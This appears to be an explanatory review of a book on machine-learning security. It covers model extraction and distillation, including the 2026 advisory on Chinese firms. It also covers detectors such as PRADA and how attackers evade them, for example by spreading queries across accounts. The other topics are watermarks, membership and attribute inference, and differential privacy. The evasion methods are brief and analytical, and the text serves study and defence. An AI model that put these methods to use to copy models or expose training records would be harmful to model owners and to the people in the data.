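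Adversarial training is the odd item on the list, because it teaches a model to resist perturbed inputs, which an extraction attacker does not need. Sotiropoulos may be thinking of the attacks that do query with slightly altered pictures to explore the decision boundary. However, *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and de Magalhães, 2022) found that adversarially trained image classifiers were easier to copy than ordinary ones. Their copies were up to 1.2 times as accurate, needed less than three quarters as many queries, and inherited some of the resistance to adversarial examples. Owners may still want adversarial training against evasion, but they should not count it as protection against extraction.

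### Noticing an attack in progress

The best-known detector is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019. It measures how far each new query from a customer is from the nearest earlier query that got the same label. In ordinary traffic, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who generates queries by slightly altering earlier ones produces a different pattern. PRADA tests the fit to the bell curve with the Shapiro-Wilk test and raises an alarm when the score W falls below a threshold δ.

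PRADA, a detector built by Juuti and colleagues, caught every earlier extraction attack they tried and raised no false alarms. Those attacks relied on synthetic queries. PRADA misses attackers who send natural photographs, as in *Knockoff Nets*, because the distances between their queries look normal. Atli and colleagues then built a detector for that case, which looks for pictures unlike those the service normally receives. It works against attackers who use unrelated pictures, but those who have relevant ones can get past it. A simpler way to evade any detector that judges one customer at a time is to spread the queries over many accounts.

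### After the copy exists

Sotiropoulos uses "recovery" to mean actions that counter the harm a clone does, starting with identifying the clone. One tool he covers is watermarking, in which the owner trains the model to give strange but predetermined labels to a secret set of pictures. If a rival's model gives the same strange labels, it probably came from the original. With ten classes, an unrelated model would match about 10 of 100 secret labels by chance, so a match on 70 would be very strong evidence.

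Getting the watermark into the copy is difficult. If an attacker never sends anything like the secret pictures, the copy may never learn their strange labels, so researchers have tried to tie the watermark to the features that the model uses for its normal work. Xiao, Ye and colleagues, in *Class-feature Watermark*, argue that others had tested such watermarks too gently. They designed a removal attack that cut the success rate of existing watermarks by at least 88%. Their alternative turns the secret pictures into an extra class, and it kept a success rate of about 70% or more in copies, even after the removal attack. That is a good result, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and new attacks have often defeated earlier watermarks.

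Even a perfect watermark only helps the owner prove where a copy came from. The owner also needs access to query the suspect model and a contract or law to enforce. A watermark therefore poses little risk to an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it to practise evasion.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is now the subject of an international dispute. In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies used cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically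 when a provider blocked them. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest line, since the figure had led markets to believe that a leading model could be cheap to train.

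Some details in the advisory are puzzling. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. It also lists GPT-oss-20b for Moonshot, though OpenAI publishes that model for anyone to download. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every entry.

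China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

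Part of the disagreement is about what counts as theft. Distillation is not illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors. In July talks, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

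In his book, under *Model cloning with LLMs using a secondary model*, Sotiropoulos writes that the functional extraction method from his earlier chapter does not scale to large language models. That method used a generative adversarial network, a pair of competing models, to copy the target. With a language model, the attacker instead uses the API to produce a set of instructions and answers, then trains an existing base model on it. His example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built in 2023 by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 such pairs from an OpenAI model.

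Distillation follows the same steps as *Knockoff Nets*, querying a model, recording its answers and training a new model on them, but usually with a different aim. A developer who distils wants particular skills, such as coding or mathematical reasoning, and doesn't care whether the new model agrees with the old one elsewhere. The developer also starts from a model that is already capable, so a small amount of data can improve it substantially. In one project described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. That is about a twelfth of the number of queries in the *Knockoff Nets* experiments, for a far larger model. The result is not a copy of o1, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's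 full capabilities.

This makes the defences harder to apply. A request for help with a programming problem looks like ordinary use, and 5,000 of them would hardly stand out on a busy service. The agencies recommend watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. They also recommend sharing information between providers, which addresses the weakness of detectors that monitor one account at a time, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less valuable. Altering answers depends on identifying distillers accurately. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would then belong to honest customers, who would be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

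## Privacy attacks: learning about the training data

Copying a model harms its owner, but the privacy attacks in chapter 9 of Sotiropoulos's book can also harm the people whose records the owner used for training, such as a hospital's patients. He divides these attacks into model inversion, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct training data, and inference attacks, in which the attacker deduces facts about that data.

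### Reconstructing a face

The inversion attack that Sotiropoulos presents first dates from 2015, when Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart aimed it at face recognition. The service returns a confidence score for each person it knows. The attacker picks a name, submits a blank picture, and keeps changing the picture so that the score for that name rises:

x ← x + η · ∇ₓ fₜ(x; θ)

Here fₜ is the confidence for person t and η is the size of each step. The search is much the same as in targeted evasion, except that the attacker doesn't need a photograph to start from and can change the picture as much as they like.

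An attacker with only black-box access can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each number in the picture and seeing how the score changes. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, that takes 3,073 queries per step. Rounding the scores hides most of these small changes, but an attacker who has already extracted a good copy of the model can run the whole search on the copy.

The result is the picture that best fits what the model has learned about the class, and it may not match any training photograph. If each class is one person, the picture may be a recognisable portrait. In ImRecS, the "airplane" class covers thousands of different planes, so the attacker would probably get a vague shape that reveals nothing about any one of them.

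### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developers trained on it. This matters most when everyone in the data has something in common. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the data has learned his diagnosis.

Sotiropoulos explains that the attack exploits overfitting or memorisation, which make a model perform better on its training data than on new data. The simplest method is to calculate the model's loss on the record and guess "member" if the loss is low. However, the loss can also be low on an easy record that wasn't in the training data, and fairly high on an unusual one that was.

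The attacker can correct for this with shadow models, which imitate the target. They train some with the record and some without it, and compare the target's loss with both groups. With invented figures:

| Record | Average loss, record left out | Average loss, record included | Standard deviation in each group | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unusual | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

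The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, ranks records by how much more likely the target's loss is if it trained on the record than if it didn't. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve, that ratio is about 11 for the unusual record, with its loss of 0.9, but only about 1.6 for the easy record, with its loss of 0.10. LiRA would therefore rank the unusual record as the more likely member, whereas an attacker going by loss alone would pick the easy one.

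### Judging an attack by its false alarms

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous such an attack is. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. An attack that flags ten members and nobody else is only 50.5% accurate, barely better than guessing, yet it has exposed ten people with certainty. Another attack that flags 600 members and 400 non-members is 60% accurate, but the attacker can't rely on it for any particular person. Researchers therefore look at the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack catches) when the false-positive rate is low, say 1% or less.

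As with detecting distillers, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when true cases are rare. If an attack catches 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about 91% of the candidates it flags are members when half of all candidates are, but only about 9% when one in a hundred is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell from near-perfect to much lower levels when the tests used realistic proportions of members and models that generalised well. Standard techniques against overfitting removed much of LiRA's advantage without making the models less accurate.

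That is good news for developers, because they have other reasons to prevent overfitting. But the evidence covers only one attack, and a better one might still succeed. The same study found that LiRA's results were least stable for the records with the most extreme scores, which are the ones an attacker would act on.

### Attacks on language models

Shadow models take a lot of computation when the target is a language model, because the attacker has to train many language models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA using 128 at a time. They mainly report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives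 1.

When the models trained on each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition helped the attacker. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.620 after one pass over all the data to 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data. Half of all the candidates were in the training data, so random guessing would have found about 500. LiRA found 713, so more than a quarter of its most confident answers were wrong. The researchers also could not get the model to reproduce the training texts that LiRA had identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training data may still be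 unable to reconstruct it.

Attacks that need less computation do about as well. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. The best two averaged an AUC of 0.68. One compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Its average AUC was 0.59 on data from the first stage of training and 0.78 on data from the middle stage. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data, because curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else.

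Earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many had used texts written after the model's training cutoff as the non-members. A reader can tell these from older texts without consulting the model. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members for wording, and for date and quality where they could. They then checked that a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

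These results suggest that membership inference is a weak threat to someone whose text was used once, among billions of others, to train a large model. The threat is probably greater when a hospital trains a model on a few thousand patient letters and repeats each one several times during training.

### Attributes and averages

Sotiropoulos treats attribute inference and property inference as two names for the same attack, which he says is "not about a specific individual". Elsewhere, he says the attack can also target "individual properties" of the training data, and even the model's architecture. Separating the two terms is clearer. Property inference concerns the dataset as a whole, as in his example of an attacker who works out the average age of the people whose data trained a health prediction model, while attribute inference concerns an unknown feature of one person or record.

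For property inference, he describes training a second model, a meta-classifier, to infer the property from the target model. In the age example, an attacker could train shadow models on groups of patients with different average ages, record how each model behaves, and train the meta-classifier to estimate the average age from that behaviour. The attacker would then apply the meta-classifier to the target. The result might embarrass the hospital or help a competitor, but it wouldn't identify any patient.

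Attribute inference can look more alarming than it is. Suppose an attacker knows Anna's age and weight and that she has heart disease, and wants to know whether she smokes. Among people of her age and weight, 20% smoke. The attacker gives a hospital's model her details twice, once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and it predicts heart disease with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she smokes rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.99/0.30 = 0.825, which is a probability of 45%.

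If the hospital had trained the model without Anna's record and the model had given 0.80 and 0.30, the attacker would still have reached 40%, because smoking and heart disease go together in everyone else's data. Only the last five points are a leak from Anna's record. The other twenty come from that correlation, which the attacker could have found in a medical journal, and removing her record wouldn't protect her from it. A test of attribute inference therefore has to include people who were not in the training data. If the attack works equally well on them, it is not evidence that the model leaks its training records.

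Sotiropoulos's demonstration doesn't separate the two. He uses ART to test whether an attacker can detect a "sensitive" feature of CIFAR-10 pictures, namely whether they show an automobile. But the classifier is built to label what a picture shows, so an attacker could get this from its normal output. He also lists automobiles as class 0, but class 0 in CIFAR-10 is airplanes.

### The protections in chapter 10

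Sotiropoulos covers six kinds of protection, which apply at different points between collecting the data and answering a query.

| Technique | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | People's identities in the dataset | Anyone whom the remaining details still single out |
| Differential privacy | Each record's influence on a result or model | Patterns across the whole population |
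| Federated learning | Raw data, which stays with its owner | The updates that owners send, and the finished model |
| Split learning | Raw data, which stays with its owner | The signals that owners send, and the finished model |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's data from the other parties | The result |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data from the computer that processes it | The result, once someone decrypts it |

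Sotiropoulos begins with simple anonymisation, which means deleting sensitive fields, masking them, replacing them with a hash (a scrambled code), or adding noise to numbers. An attacker can identify hashed names by hashing every name in a phone book and looking for matches. His more advanced method is k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on identifying details such as postcode. If everyone in such a group has the same illness, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group still learns the neighbour's illness.

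In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send back only the updated model or its weights. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from a series by a British government body and NIST, warns that researchers have still extracted information. In split learning, the client runs the data through the network's first layers and sends the resulting signals to a server, which runs the rest. Those signals depend on the data, so they may also reveal something about it.

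Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. Three hospitals could find their total number of cases if each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each hospital then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums add up to the total. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read.

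Federated learning, split learning and both kinds of encrypted computation protect data during processing. They do little against the attacks in chapter 9, because the finished model gives much the same answers as one trained in the ordinary way. An attacker can still query it to try to infer whether a record was in the training data. Of the six, only differential privacy limits how much the model itself can reveal about a record.

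### What differential privacy guarantees

Sotiropoulos calls differential privacy the "gold standard in privacy but also hard to adopt". The idea is that a result should be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

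For a model, M is the whole training process and its output is the trained parameters. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails.

This puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let S be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to say "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate, and if it wasn't, it is the false-positive rate. Ignoring δ,

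true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

An attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of members when ε = 1, even if the attacker has the weights. The limit rises to 7.4% when ε = 2. When ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Applying the definition to the models that make the attacker say "non-member" lowers the limit to 99.97%, which still allows an attack to identify almost every member.

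Sotiropoulos writes that differential privacy makes it "virtually impossible" to infer an individual's data, but whether it does depends on ε. A model with ε = 8 may well resist every known attack, but the evidence for its privacy would then be that those attacks failed, not the differential privacy proof.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Developers usually achieve this guarantee with a method called DP-SGD, which changes two things about ordinary training. In each step, they calculate the gradient gᵢ for each example separately and shorten it if it is longer than a limit C:

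ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖₂)

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An unusual patient can then pull the model no harder than anyone else. The developers add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and update the parameters:

θ ← θ − (η / B) · (Σ ḡᵢ + noise)

Here η is the step size and B the number of examples in the batch. Each step reveals a little about the data, so the developers also have to track how much training reveals in total. Large batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples.

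*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD protects against the wrong attacker. It guards against someone who holds the model's weights, while users of a deployed model normally see only its outputs. The objection has some force when the developer keeps the weights private, since the service may then sacrifice accuracy for protection it doesn't need, but it doesn't apply when the developer publishes them.

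### The price in accuracy

Google published the weights of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained entirely with DP-SGD. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the training took 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 sequences, and reached ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares its benchmark scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

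| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also uses the older Gemma 2 training data and recipe. But when the team gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages, they found no case where it continued with the original text or a close match. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

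The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), not a person or a document. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If a passage appears in two sequences, the guarantee for the pair weakens to ε = 4, which raises the limit at a 1% false-positive rate from 7.4% to about 55%. With seven copies, ε is 14 and there is no useful limit.

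Benchmarks may also understate the loss in performance from differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it then generated. On AI topics new to the model, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, but only 31.6% after differentially private training with ε = 8, which was no better than the 32.9% before either kind of training. On science topics the loss was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models.

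Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it. Some effect like this is hard to avoid, because differential privacy requires the model to depend very little on anything that appears in only one record. DP-SGD cannot distinguish a patient's secret from a rare but useful medical fact. The results for ε = 8 are especially discouraging, since the hospital would accept lower accuracy in return for a guarantee that sets no useful limit on membership inference.

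### What differential privacy leaves open

Differential privacy would still let the attacker infer from other people's data that Anna has a 40% chance of smoking. It also would not hide the patients' average age, which hardly changes when one person leaves a large dataset. Vakanski (2024) explains in *Defenses against Privacy Attacks* that privacy techniques are meant to let analysts learn about trends without revealing individual records. A hospital that considers the trend confidential, or a company that wants to prevent copying of its model, needs some other protection, such as limiting who can query the model.

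### When adversarial training increases the leak

A defence against one attack can make another easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal, in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), found that adversarial training and related defences could increase an attacker's advantage over guessing in membership inference by up to 4.5 times. This training keeps the loss low around each training picture as well as on it, so each picture can influence the model more, and the model's behaviour on training pictures and new ones can differ more.

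Later work suggests that this can happen but doesn't always. In 2020, Jamie Hayes identified settings in which ordinary models overfit more than adversarially trained ones, and others in which they overfit less. The amount of training data was an important factor. Croce and colleagues measured membership leakage for models on the RobustBench leaderboard and found that it varied widely, with some defended models leaking less than an ordinary one. Leakage depended mostly on how much better a model did on its training images than on new ones.

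Developers can measure that gap before they deploy a model. A hospital that wants its scan classifier to resist evasion should test for membership leakage again after adversarial training, using the model it plans to deploy.
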